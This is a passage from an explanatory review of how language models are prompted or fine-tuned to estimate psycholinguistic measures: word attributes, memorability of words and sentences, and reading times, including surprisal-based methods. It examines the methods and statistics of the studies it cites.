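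Fine-tuning also brought the values of the estimates closer to the human ratings. The study converts the distance d between a model's 11 estimates and the 11 human ratings into a similarity score, 1/(1 + d). The average score rose from .16 to .41. On the 0 to 5 rating scale, this corresponds to a typical error per attribute of roughly 1.6 points before training and 0.4 after.

These gains are large partly because the correlations were so low before fine-tuning. Untuned GPT-4o mini's correlation for vision was −.08, whereas Trott got .66 from GPT-4 on a different set of items. The researchers took a single answer at temperature 0, and a weighted average might have recovered some of the missing information without any training.

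Training on sensory ratings also improved the estimates for body parts. For the five body parts alone, the score on the word-pair comparison rose from .11 in the untuned model to .35 in the Dutch version, which was not trained on ratings of movement. The study highlights hand and arm actions, for which the Dutch version's correlation reached .68. The size of that improvement is unclear because the paper gives the untuned model's correlation as .51 in one place and .14 in another.

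Fine-tuning on the multiple-choice questions helped much less. On five of the 11 attributes, the question version did no better than the untuned model, and its score for body parts rose only to .14. The researchers conclude that improvements carry over poorly between tasks. But the question version had 800 training examples and the English version had more than 30 times as many, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the task from that of the amount of training. A fairer comparison would use a version trained on just 800 ratings.

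Transfer between languages also seems to depend on the attribute. When Conde and colleagues trained a model on English familiarity ratings and tested it on Spanish, German and Dutch words, the results gradually got worse. They give no figures, but it makes sense that familiarity would transfer less well than sensory ratings. The taste of a lemon doesn't depend on the language, but a word can be common in one language while its translation is rare in another. For familiarity, a few hundred ratings in the target language may be more useful than thousands in English.

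### Gaps in the training sample

A tuned model also reproduces the limits of its training data. The Spanish ratings came from a study that mostly used words people learn by the age of 12 and had raters put every word learned after 11 into a single category, "11+". A word learned at 12 therefore looked the same as one learned at 18, and the tuned model gave all late-learned words an age of 10 or 11. Held-out words from the same study would not have revealed the problem, because their human values had the same cap. Revealing it requires testing the model on late-learned words from another source.

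The English study shows a milder version. Its training words covered the full range of ages but included few late ones. Over 28,054 words, the human norms went up to 21 and the tuned estimates only to 16. All the large disagreements that the researchers list are late-learned words that the model placed too early:

| Word | Tuned estimate | Human norm |
|---|---|---|
| *colicky* | 10 | 15 |
| *snarky* | 11 | 16.6 |
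| *sagacity* | 14 | 19 |
| *Twitter* | 12 | 18.1 |
| *app* | 10 | 18.3 |

For *Twitter* and *app*, the model may be closer to the truth for today's children, since the human ratings date from 2012. The other errors may be a normal effect of regression. When a regression is uncertain, it minimises its expected error by estimating closer to the average, so its estimates vary less than the true values. With a correlation of .89 and a standard deviation of 2.69 years in the human norms, a regression would produce estimates with a standard deviation of .89 × 2.69 = 2.39 years. The standard deviation was 2.25 for the tuned model and 3.28 for the untuned model. Researchers who need estimates for late-learned words should therefore include more of these words in the training set rather than rely on a good overall correlation.

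Choosing training words at random from 120,000 English words would waste much of the raters' time on words that hardly anyone knows. Conde and colleagues suggest leaving most of these out and adding words for which different prompts produce different estimates, or whose estimated familiarity does not fit their frequency. Training only on these unusual cases could distort the estimates for ordinary words, so they recommend also including words that the model already gets right. They warn that a model trained only on dictionary forms may be unreliable for plurals, other inflected forms and compounds.

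A fine-tuned model copies its human data so closely that it also copies the data's biases. The English study argues that a fine-tuned model may therefore provide less new information than an untuned one. This is a good reason to publish estimates from both, as Conde and colleagues recommend.

### Does fine-tuning draw out knowledge or add it?

There are two main explanations for why a few thousand examples can have such a large effect. One is that the model already represents the attribute and fine-tuning teaches it to report it. Conde and colleagues guess that the important changes happen in the model's later layers, which turn internal information into an answer. The other is that the model learns a new rule for combining things it represents about words, such as their frequency and meaning, into a number it could not have produced before. The study of the senses is closer to this view,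 since it concludes that fine-tuning reorganises how the model represents concepts.

Its main evidence is that the untuned and tuned models were most accurate on different words. The correlation between the two models' accuracy on each word was −.05 for the English version. The researchers argue that a general improvement would have kept the words in roughly the same order of accuracy. But a simple change of scale could also have changed that order. If an untuned model gave every word half its human value, apart from small random errors, it would be furthest off for the highest-rated words. If training only taught it to double its answers, the remaining errors would be random and have little to do with the old ones, even though the model still ranked the words by rating exactly as before.

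Fine-tuning changed more than the scale of the model's answers, because the correlations for single attributes rose sharply, and doubling every answer cannot raise a correlation. However, the researchers could examine only the answers, since OpenAI does not release GPT-4o mini's weights. The improvement could come from reorganised concepts or from a better way of turning the existing concepts into answers.

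Other results fit the view that the models already had the information before fine-tuning. Weighting Llama's answers by their probabilities raised its correlation with human familiarity by .30 without any training. The German model became sensitive to spelling errors after seeing only correctly spelled words, so it must have drawn on what it had already learned about spelling. The transfer from the senses to body parts is weaker evidence, because people often handle the things they can feel, so a rule learned for touch would also give fairly good estimates for the hand.

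A third possibility is that fine-tuning helps the model recall published norms. Kuperman's norms and the English sensory ratings had been online for years, so the model's original training data may have included the ratings for words held out of fine-tuning. The small gains on the unpublished reading and writing norms are compatible with this, though the change of question could also explain them.

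Two experiments on an open-weight model would help separate these explanations. The first would fit a regression that predicts ratings from the untuned model's embeddings, using the same training words as the fine-tuning. If it predicted new, unpublished ratings as well as the tuned model did, the untuned model already contained the necessary information in a form that a simple equation can use. The second would train the model on an invented attribute that no text has described, such as an arbitrary mixture of concreteness, pleasantness and word length. If 2,000 examples worked as well for this attribute as for a real one, learning quickly from a small sample would not be evidence that a model had already represented the attribute.

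## Memorability: prompting fails and fine-tuning succeeds

Without fine-tuning, language models are very poor at estimating which words and sentences people will remember. Clark and colleagues found essentially no correlation between three models' estimates and people's memory performance, whether or not the prompt included examples. After fine-tuning on a few hundred human scores, the same models predicted memorability better than a regression on the known influences on memory.

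### What the score measures

Memorability scores come from an experiment in which people watch a long series of items and press a key whenever they think one is a repeat. *What makes a word memorable?* (Mahowald, Isola and colleagues, 2014) describes an early version with 2,222 words. Each word stayed on the screen for one second, followed by a 1.4-second gap. The repeats used for scoring came 91 to 109 words after the first showing, so people had to remember a word for about four minutes. Other repeats, one every ten words, checked that people were paying attention.

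The scores therefore measure recognition after a short delay. They may not predict well which words people can recall without seeing them again. Word frequency, for example, affects recognition and recall differently, as Aka, Bhatia and McCoy (2023) note in *Semantic determinants of memorability*.

An item's score is the proportion of correct responses to it. Suppose that 100 people each see a sentence twice. If 90 of them correctly don't press the key the first time and 80 correctly press it the second time, the sentence scores (90 + 80) / 200 = .85. People who pressed the key at random would score about .5, so in practice scores range roughly from .5 to 1. "We want to make it better." scored .56, which is little better than guessing, "The weather was warm and dry." scored .79, and "Does olive oil work for tanning?" scored an almost perfect .98.

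### What people remember

Mahowald and colleagues explain word memorability by proposing that people store the meaning a word brings to mind, not the word itself. Someone who reads *happy* may store a meaning that *glad* would also have produced, and later can't tell which of the two they saw. Words with several meanings cause a different problem. *Light* might suggest a lamp the first time and a low weight the second, so the repeat doesn't match what the reader stored. *Pineapple* is easy to recognise because it has one meaning and practically no synonyms.

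The theory did well in their experiment. Predictions from people's counts of synonyms and meanings had a Spearman correlation of .51 with memorability. Adding valence, arousal, concreteness, imageability and familiarity raised the correlation only to .57.

For sentences, the important property is how much the meaning differs from that of other sentences. Clark, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning distinctiveness as a key predictor of sentence memorability*, measured this with Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into an embedding:

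distinctiveness(s) = average of [1 − cos(s, t)] over many other sentences t

Here cos(s, t) is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of sentences s and t, and it is close to 1 when the sentences mean nearly the same thing. According to the poster *Meaning distinctiveness predicts sentence memorability* (2025), the most distinctive sentence in the experiment by this measure was "Texas steak dinner on a stick?"

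In a regression, distinctiveness and the average memorability of a sentence's words had similar effects (coefficients of .31 and .33). Common words made a sentence slightly harder to remember (−.10). Distinctiveness mattered more when the individual words were forgettable, which makes sense because ordinary words can still combine into an odd meaning. People more often mistook a new sentence for a repeat if an earlier sentence in the experiment had a similar meaning or shared a content word.

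Clark, Tuckute and colleagues think this happens because memories become less exact over time. A slightly inexact memory of the olive oil sentence still resembles no other sentence, but one of "We want to make it better" could have come from many sentences.

### Three models, three ways of asking

Clark and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B on the 2,500 sentences and on 2,109 words, whose scores Greta Tuckute and her co-workers had published in 2025. They also tested reading times, with quite different results. Clark and colleagues left out a fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, because it sometimes wrote computer code instead of answering. The same model had given usable familiarity estimates in the test by Conde and colleagues, so the prompt may have been part of the problem.

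Each model gave zero-shot estimates, few-shot estimates with three examples, and, after fine-tuning on 25% of the items, estimates for the other 75%.

They compared these estimates with regressions on known predictors. For words, the predictors were number of synonyms, number of meanings and frequency. For sentences, the predictors were distinctiveness, average word memorability and average word frequency. The table compares the methods by R².

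| | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Items used for fine-tuning | 527 | 625 |
| Zero-shot and few-shot prompting | about 0 | about 0 |
| Regression on three known predictors | .28 | .32 |
| Fine-tuned models | .53–.59 | .45–.49 |
| Approximate ceiling | .73 | .72 |

The regressions had the advantage of learning from 75% of the items, three times as many as the language models. The extra data hardly matters with three predictors, since a few hundred items are enough to fit them well. It matters more for the study's embedding regressions, which had to fit 300 coefficients for words and 384 for sentences. The fine-tuned models also beat these regressions on most of the study's datasets, despite having less training data.

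The ceilings in the table are estimates from the reliability of the human scores. When Clark, Tuckute and colleagues split their participants into two groups, the groups' scores for the same sentences correlated at .56. By the Spearman-Brown formula, scores from all the participants together have a reliability of

(2 × .56) / (1 + .56) = .72

and this is also the highest R² to expect from estimates without random error. The fine-tuned models therefore captured about two thirds of the variation in sentence memorability that any method could capture. For words they captured roughly three quarters, though that ceiling is less certain because it comes from the early version of the word experiment, where the two halves correlated at .58.

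The figure of .58 is the correlation between two noisy halves of the human data. A good predictor can correlate more strongly with the human scores, because only one side of that comparison is noisy. Mahowald and colleagues treated .58 as the highest possible correlation and, since their full set of predictors reached .57, concluded that almost nothing remained to explain. The fine-tuned models' R² values correspond to correlations of .73 to .77 with the published word scores, so synonyms, meanings and the other norms evidently leave out a good deal of what makes a word memorable.

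Contamination is less of a concern here than with concreteness, because a model that had memorised the scores should have done better than zero when asked for them. GPT-4o mini was also released in July 2024, before Clark, Tuckute and colleagues presented their sentence results.

### Why a plain question fails

People are bad at this task too. For sentences, the correlation between judged and measured memorability is only .24. For images it is negative, according to earlier work that Clark and colleagues cite, so the pictures people judge more memorable tend to be less memorable. The McGovern Institute reports that images with people in them are generally the most memorable and natural landscapes the least. Perhaps people expect to remember a beautiful view and then confuse it with other beautiful views.

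People write down their beliefs about memory far more often than they write down recognition scores, so a prompt may elicit common beliefs about memory, which are mostly wrong. Clark and colleagues similarly speculate that the features that make an item memorable are not obvious.

This explanation predicts a weak correlation, though, and not necessarily zero. A model that perfectly reproduced people's average judgments of the sentences would correlate with memorability at .24, which is an R² of .06. If its estimates correlated with people's judgments at .6, and had no other connection with memory, the expected correlation would be

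.6 × .24 = .14

or an R² of .02. Clark and colleagues describe R² values of .02 to .05 elsewhere in their study as low, and the memorability estimates as essentially uncorrelated with human scores. The models probably did even worse than .02, in which case they may not have matched common belief very well either.

The idea that models repeat people's mistaken beliefs about memorability is plausible but untested. Testing it directly would mean asking people and models to rate the same items, then correlating their ratings. Clark and colleagues did not do this. Huff and Ulakci (2025), in *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory*, collected ratings from both for 44 sentences, but reported only how well each predicted memory.

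Making estimates too high or too close together does not by itself lower their correlation with human scores, so neither error can explain the failure. Adding three examples with real scores did not help either, though three may be too few to show which features matter. The models' probabilities may also have contained some information that their answers did not, as happened with Llama's familiarity estimates. Clark and colleagues took a single answer at temperature 0, so their results don't rule this out.

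Other research supports the view that the information needed to predict memorability is available to a system that can learn from human performance. Aka and colleagues trained machine-learning models on data from word-memory experiments, using the words' meanings, and these models predicted memorability better than people did. Simpson, Wixted and Brady note in *Memorability as An Emergent Property* that two neural networks, MemNet and ResMem, predict with considerable accuracy how well people remember an image, using only the image. These networks are closer to a fine-tuned model than to a prompted one, so their success is no reason to expect a chatbot to rate a photograph's memorability accurately.

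### When chatbot ratings seem to predict memory

Ulakci et al. (2025), in *Towards a psychology of machines*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about zero-shot prompting. They used 45 garden-path sentences, which readers misread at first. In "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house," for example, *wine* initially seems to be what Bill drinks. Each sentence followed either a fitting sentence ("Bill has chronic alcoholism.") or an unfitting one ("Bill likes to play golf.").

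GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the memorability of each garden-path sentence from 1 to 10, 100 times in each context. Both gave higher ratings after a fitting sentence. Gemini, for example, averaged 5.80 after a fitting sentence and 4.90 otherwise. Then 85 people read the sentences and took a surprise recognition test. They also did better on sentences they had read in a fitting context, by a moderate 0.62 standard deviations.

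The models were right about the difference between the two contexts, but this does not show that they could predict which sentences people would remember. The invented figures below show how a model can do the first and fail completely at the second.

| Sentence | Model's rating, fitting context | People correct, fitting context | Model's rating, unfitting context | People correct, unfitting context |
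|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | .80 | 2 | .65 |
| B | 5 | .90 | 2 | .75 |
| C | 7 | .80 | 4 | .65 |
| D | 7 | .90 | 4 | .75 |
| Average | 6 | .85 | 3 | .70 |

The model correctly gives higher ratings in the fitting context. Within each context, though, the correlation between its ratings and people's performance is exactly 0, because the model rates C and D higher while people remember B and D better. Pooling all eight pairs of numbers would give a correlation of .69, due entirely to the difference between contexts.

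The difference between contexts is also much easier to predict. The prompt contained both sentences, so the model had information about whether they fitted together, and its relatedness ratings followed the same pattern as people's. It then only had to apply the common belief, correct in this case, that people remember things better when they make sense. Clark and colleagues gave their models isolated items with no such clue.

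Ulakci et al. also report a subtler similarity in the unfitting context. GPT-4 gave higher memorability ratings to sentences that were more related to their context sentence, and people also remembered such sentences better. This result concerns differences between sentences, but it links relatedness to GPT-4's ratings and to people's memory separately, so it doesn't test whether GPT-4 gave its highest ratings to the sentences that people remembered best.

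Huff and Ulakci ran that test with the same sentences, 78 participants and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o). Participants rated each sentence's memorability just after reading it and later took a recognition test. Their ratings predicted which sentences they would get right, with slopes of .167 in the fitting context and .104 in the unfitting one. The slopes for the models' ratings were between .013 and .045, and none differed significantly from zero.

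The models may have been worse than people at predicting memory item by item, but Huff and Ulakci's data are too imprecise to support their conclusion that this ability is uniquely human. All six confidence intervals for the models' slopes include zero, but they also include the human slope for the same context. For GPT-4o in the fitting context, the interval runs from −.159 to .248.

The comparison also favoured people because each participant predicted their own memory and could take into account that they had been distracted or had not understood a sentence. This information was not available to a model. A fairer comparison would have averaged the human ratings for each sentence and used the averages to predict other people's memory. The study by Clark and colleagues is much better evidence that zero-shot prompting fails, since it covers thousands of items and compares the estimates with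 scores averaged over many people.

### Scores depend on the other items

Simpson and colleagues argue that memorability depends largely on what else people see in the experiment, but asking how memorable a sentence is treats memorability as a property of the sentence itself. They simulated memory for 1,600 items with random features, so no item could be memorable in itself. Some items still scored consistently higher than others across 10,000 simulated experiments, and these tended to be the items least similar to the rest (r = −.56 between memorability and similarity to the other items).

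They also tested people's memory for images and could make memorable ones forgettable, and the reverse, by changing which images appeared together. But in earlier work that they discuss, images studied with others of the same kind, such as amusement parks among amusement parks, kept much of their memorability ranking when people studied them among mixed scenes instead (Spearman's ρ = .60).

This may be another reason prompting fails, since the prompt doesn't include the other sentences. It can't be the whole reason, because Sentence-BERT distinctiveness predicts memorability even though it compares a sentence with large collections of text rather than the list a participant saw. An untuned model could in principle do the same.

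The dependence on other items matters more when researchers use fine-tuned estimates. The 625 training sentences, all six words long, came from the same varied collection as the test sentences, so fine-tuning may have taught the models partly what stands out in that collection. Clark and colleagues suggest that tuned models could help psychologists choose matched materials for experiments. But if every sentence in a new experiment is about cooking, the olive oil sentence may lose much of its advantage, and the model's estimate of about .98 would be too high. A researcher with such a narrow set would need to collect scores for some of the sentences, in lists like those planned for the experiment, before relying on the model for the rest.

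## Reading times: asking for milliseconds, computing surprisal, or fine-tuning

Language models can estimate some reading times when simply asked, which they could not do for memorability. In tests by Clark and colleagues, untuned models' estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how long readers' eyes rest on each word, but almost none of the variation in self-paced reading times. Fine-tuning improved both kinds of estimate, though not for every model. An older method in psychology is to compute each word's surprisal from a model's probabilities. This method has a theoretical basis and works with small, free models, but studies since about 2022 have found that the models best at predicting text are worse than weaker models at predicting reading times.

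### What the two experiments measure

In self-paced reading, the time between key presses includes reading the word, deciding to go on and moving a finger. People often press the key before they have finished processing a word, so a difficult word also slows them down on the words after it, an effect called spillover. In "The baker put the violin in the oven," the odd word is *violin*, but much of the delay may appear at *in* and *the*. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) therefore tests for slowdowns at the critical word and the next two.

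Eye-tracking lets people read normally, without pressing a key to move to the next word, though spillover still occurs. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, note that the average gaze duration is generally under 250 milliseconds. In the two collections they analysed, readers looked just once at more than 80% of words before moving on.

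The same eye movements yield several norms. *Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times* (Škrjanec and Demberg, 2026) divides them into early and late measures. Suppose someone looks at a word for 220 milliseconds, goes back to earlier words for 400, returns for 150 and then reads on. The gaze duration is 220, because it ends when the eyes first leave the word. The total reading time is 220 + 150 = 370. The go-past time, which runs until the reader moves on to new text, is 220 + 400 + 150 = 770. A model that predicts one of these well may not predict the others.

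Self-paced times are also noisier, which Clark and colleagues suggest limits how well any model can predict them. They don't report the reliability of either set of times, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two kinds of reading time comes from the models and how much from the human data.

### Asking for milliseconds

Clark and colleagues gave the models a whole sentence and asked how many milliseconds an average reader would spend on each word. The design was otherwise the same as for memorability. The table gives R² for each method.

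| | Self-paced reading | Gaze duration |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Natural Stories: 433 sentences, 10,256 words | OneStop news articles: 1,213 sentences, 36,120 words |
| Sentences used for fine-tuning | 108 | 303 |
| Zero-shot prompting | .02–.05 | about .27 |
| Few-shot prompting | – | about .35 |
| Regression on word length, frequency and surprisal | .08 | below .57 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o mini | within .15–.21 | .57 |
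| Fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen | within .15–.21 | below their own prompted results, and as low as .08 |

The fine-tuning samples contain few sentences, but each sentence supplies a reading time for every word. At the average sentence length, 108 sentences contain about 2,600 words and 303 contain about 9,000. These totals are close to or above the few thousand words that researchers have used to fine-tune a model on lexical decision times.

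Memorised reading times are unlikely to explain the results. Natural Stories has been public for longer than OneStop, which was described in 2025, after the release of GPT-4o mini. If the models were recalling published times, they should have done better on Natural Stories than on OneStop.

For self-paced reading, the tuned models explained about twice as much as the regression. But the regression used only each word's own length, frequency and surprisal, so it could not account for spillover from earlier words. A second regression did about as well as the tuned models using embeddings from BERT, an older language model whose embedding for a word also reflects the words around it. Much of the tuned models' advantage over the first regression may therefore come from information about neighbouring words, which a simple regression could also include.

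For gaze duration, the tuned GPT-4o mini beat every regression in the study, including the one on BERT embeddings. The tuned Gemma and Qwen failed on the same data, although they probably had the relevant information. Both had improved with fine-tuning on self-paced times, and their prompted estimates of gaze duration were reasonable. Clark and colleagues attribute the failure to the fine-tuning process. They tuned these two models with LoRA at reduced numerical precision and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o mini is the better model for the task. Fine-tuning can make estimates worse, so researchers need to compare a tuned model with its untuned version on held-out sentences.

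The tuned GPT-4o mini's R² for self-paced reading times fell close to 0 beyond about the 25th word of a sentence, while its R² for gaze duration stayed near .6 even far into a sentence. Clark and colleagues mention that few of the training sentences were long enough to contain late words. The self-paced training set was much smaller, and its sentences averaged 24 words, compared with 30 for the news articles. This seems a better explanation than the noise in self-paced times, which they also point to, because noise would have to increase along the sentence to cause a decline.

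The prompt contained a mistake in its example, "I like cats". It gave the words reading times of 100, 200 and 200 milliseconds, but then showed the required output with 200 for all three. A model that followed this output too closely would estimate the same time for every word. Clark and colleagues did not test a corrected prompt, so the effect is unknown, but the mistake could have lowered the zero-shot results. Fine-tuning used the same prompt, although there the model also saw many correct outputs.

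Researchers can also train models other than chatbots on reading times. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) describes RoBERTa-RT, which is built on RoBERTa, an earlier and much smaller language model. Its developers trained it on OneStop and other eye-tracking data to predict each word's total reading time directly from the text, so that they could estimate times for texts that nobody had read in a laboratory. Such a model takes less computing power to run than a chatbot and does not have to write its answer as a list of words and numbers. A fair test of fine-tuned chatbots would compare them with a model of this kind trained on the same sentences.

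### Computing surprisal

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, so a word with a probability of .25 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of .01 has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. According to surprisal theory, reading time rises in a straight line with this number. To convert bits into milliseconds, researchers fit a regression to human reading times:

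time(t) = a + b₀·s(t) + b₁·s(t − 1) + b₂·s(t − 2) + terms for length and frequency

Here s(t) is the surprisal of the current word, and s(t − 1) and s(t − 2) are those of the two words before it, included to allow for spillover. If b₀ were 3 milliseconds per bit (an invented figure), the word with a probability of .01 would take 3 × 4.6 ≈ 14 milliseconds longer to read than the other, all else being equal.

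Surprisal has a clear advantage as a model of reading because it depends only on words the reader has already seen. When Clark and colleagues asked for reading times in milliseconds, the prompt contained the whole sentence, so an estimate for the third word could depend on the tenth. This makes the estimates poor evidence about how people process a sentence as it unfolds, though it doesn't matter to someone who only wants accurate numbers.

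Surprisal can also outperform a model's ratings of words. In *Surprisal outperforms psycholinguistic norms as a predictor of reading times* (2026), by Martin, Conrad and colleagues, 175 German speakers aged 18 to 85 did a self-paced reading task. Surprisal from OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 explained more of the variation in their reading times than word frequency or any of five word attributes, such as familiarity and concreteness. GPT-4o mini estimated these attributes, which the title calls "norms", so the study doesn't show how well human ratings would have predicted reading times. The result is still plausible, because surprisal takes context into account, while a word's rating is the same in every sentence.

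### Instruction tuning and prompts

Most chatbots have had instruction tuning, extra training that teaches them to follow requests. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, tested whether this makes a model's surprisal more like human expectations. They compared 26 models on Natural Stories and on the Dundee Corpus, which contains eye-tracking data from people reading newspaper articles.

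Their score was the improvement in the regression when they added surprisal to length and frequency. It cannot be compared directly with the R² values of Clark and colleagues, which include whatever length and frequency explain. Higher is better:

| Model used for surprisal | Natural Stories | Dundee |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | 15.6 | 15.2 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| The same Llama 2 after instruction tuning | 5.6 | 8.7 |

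The small base models, which had no instruction tuning, did best. The effect of instruction tuning itself is less clear. On plain surprisal, the tuned version of an open-weight model fitted reading times better than its base version in eight of ten comparisons, but the GPT-3.5 models did worse than GPT-3. Kuribayashi and colleagues mainly argue that tuned models fitted worse than one would expect from base models that predict text equally well, which was true in 32 of 34 cases.

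They also put instructions before the text, such as a request to complete the sentence as simply as possible. Requests for simple grammar or vocabulary generally worked better than requests for complex language, which suggests that the models' predictions favour more elaborate sentences than readers expect. But no prompt made an instruction-tuned model perform as well as the best small base models.

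Finally, they asked the models directly for reading times. This did not work well in early trials, so they switched to the easier task of ranking the words in a sentence by how hard they are to read. Even with three examples, the rankings correlated with human reading times at between −.04 and .12. Surprisal from the same models correlated at .25 to .32 on Dundee and .16 to .19 on Natural Stories.

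Clark and colleagues' results show that this failure is no longer general. Their zero-shot R² of .27 for gaze duration corresponds to a correlation of .52. On Natural Stories, which both studies used, progress looks more modest, since their R² of .02 to .05 corresponds to a correlation of only .14 to .22. The comparison is rough because Kuribayashi and colleagues correlated ranks within each sentence, while Clark and colleagues pooled words from different sentences.

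### Why better predictors of text fit reading worse

Early studies found that the better a model predicted the next word, the better its surprisal predicted reading times. In 2023, Oh and Schuler's *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* reported the opposite for 17 models with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. Within each of three model families, every increase in size worsened the fit to reading times from the Natural Stories and Dundee corpora.

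To find out why, they looked at the words for which surprisal from the larger models predicted reading times least accurately. These models gave low surprisal to names and other words that they could predict from their vast training data, so the regression underestimated how long people took to read those words. It overestimated reading times for function words such as conjunctions, apparently to offset those underestimates.

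Oh and Linzen, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026), offer a broader account. The fit to reading improves as a model gets better at predicting text, then declines once the model is much better at it than people are. They attribute this to two kinds of memory:

- **Long-term memory.** After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model can give *Tupelo* a high probability, while many readers have never learned this or have forgotten it. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12. Llama 3's training data contained up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many.
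- **Short-term memory.** When a passage appears twice in a text, a model can predict the second copy almost perfectly. People speed up on the second copy, but much less than they would if they remembered it word for word.

Several findings support this account. Models trained on less text fit reading times better, and so do models that can use only a few recent words or that give recent words more weight. But restricting a model's training or memory changes many of its predictions at once. Oh and Linzen also call the evidence observational and preliminary.

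Michaelov and Levy propose instead that people's reading times mostly reflect simple statistics of short word sequences. The simplest case is the bigram, where the surprisal of *oil* depends only on the word before it, *olive*. Readers have to start planning their next eye movement less than half a second after first looking at the previous word, which may leave too little time to use a full understanding of the sentence.

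In one study that followed language models through training, their fit to reading times peaked at about the point where their predictions most resembled bigram statistics. For one model family, this was after about 2 billion tokens of training text. Across three model families and two eye-tracking datasets, the similarity of a model's surprisal to bigram surprisal correlated at .97 to .99 with how well it fitted gaze duration.

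Those correlations are less decisive than they look because many of the data points are stages in the training of the same models. Anything else that peaks early in training would also correlate strongly with the fit. At their best, the models also fitted reading times slightly better than the word-sequence statistics did, so they must capture something more than those statistics.

If excess knowledge is the main problem, surprisal from a large model with only an ordinary reader's knowledge should fit gaze duration much better. If readers instead don't have time to use such knowledge before their eyes move on, removing it from the model should help only to the extent that it makes the predictions more like a bigram model's. To help decide between these explanations, Oh and Linzen suggest measuring reading times for sentences about facts, then asking the participants which facts they knew.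 If people who know where Elvis was born spend less time on *Tupelo* when they first read it than people who don't, gaze duration depends on more than the previous word or two.

An existing result slightly supports Michaelov and Levy. Škrjanec and Demberg adapted models to the knowledge of German biology and physics students, then used them to predict how these students read textbooks. The adapted models better predicted the late measures (go-past and total reading time), which suggests that expert knowledge matters more when readers go back over a text.

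The pattern is less certain in languages other than English. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, considers whether the pattern also depends on genre. For English, a small base model such as the smallest GPT-2 remains the safer choice for computing surprisal, although it is outdated for almost all other uses.

Researchers can also use more than a model's final probabilities. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents a word as a long list of numbers. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) used regressions to predict reading times from these numbers in five languages. Early layers predicted English gaze duration better than surprisal did in both of their datasets. Surprisal was better in Greek and Turkish, and results for total reading time were mixed.

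Tsipidi and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the analysis with untrained networks, which would have shown how much of the fit depends on what the model had learned. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) includes this check for a different measure, based on the layer at which a model settles on a word. In untrained networks, the measure mostly added little to the predictions or made them worse, so its success in trained networks is unlikely to be due to the networks' structure alone.

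### Why an answer can differ from the model's probabilities

Experiments on simpler questions suggest that a model asked for a word's reading time does not derive its estimate from the surprisal it assigns to that word in the same sentence.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, first tested next-word prediction, the task models learn in training. For "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", the right word is *wings*. They measured the probability of *wings* directly after those words, then put the same words in a question asking for the best next word and measured the probability of *wings* as the answer. If prompting recovered the model's predictions perfectly, the two probabilities would be equal.

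They ran this test on six models with 384 simple sentences and 222 news items. The two methods gave different probabilities, and the direct method usually gave the right word a higher probability. In their other experiments, which included judgments of grammar, the two methods agreed less the further the question was from predicting the next word, and asking for milliseconds is further from it still.

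Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether a model's answers reveal anything special about its own probabilities. They gave 21 open-weight models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to the two sentences and asked the model which was better or whether each was acceptable.

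Some of the models were trained in the same way from different random starting weights. Each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a model that differed only in its starting weights. If a model could use its own probabilities to answer, the match with its own should have been closer. The average correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded .25, even within a single model.

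The answers are still informative. Song and colleagues found that nearly all the models were fairly accurate by both methods, and that those with at least 70 billion parameters were more accurate when asked than when judged by their probabilities. An answer is better seen as a separate source of information, which can be more or less accurate than the probabilities.

When a model is asked for a reading time, its answer may draw on what people have written about reading, such as that long and rare words take longer. Clark and colleagues similarly suggest that prompting works better for reading times than for memorability because the main influences on reading times are simple. An easy check is to regress the model's estimates on word length and frequency. If these reproduced most of the variation, the model would add little to what a researcher can already count or look up.

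### The same word in different sentences

A high R² for gaze duration can come almost entirely from differences between words. Clark and colleagues cite an analysis of another eye-tracking dataset in which length, frequency and surprisal together explained 60 to 80% of the variation. On OneStop, they also found that length and frequency mattered more than surprisal. A model could therefore do well by predicting a long time for *government* and a short one for *tax* in every sentence. To show that it uses context, the model must predict how the same word's reading time changes between sentences.

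In this invented example, the model gets the words right and the contexts wrong:

| Word | Sentence | Human time (ms) | Estimate (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *tax* | 1 | 200 | 215 |
| *tax* | 2 | 220 | 200 |
| *tax* | 3 | 240 | 215 |
| *government* | 4 | 300 | 315 |
| *government* | 5 | 320 | 300 |
| *government* | 6 | 340 | 315 |

Over all six rows the correlation is .94, an R² of .89. Within each word it is 0. To separate the two, a researcher can subtract each word's average from its values and correlate what is left:

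r_within = correlation between (tᵢⱼ − t̄ᵢ) and (eᵢⱼ − ēᵢ)

where tᵢⱼ is the human time for word i in sentence j, eᵢⱼ is the model's estimate, and t̄ᵢ and ēᵢ are the averages for that word.

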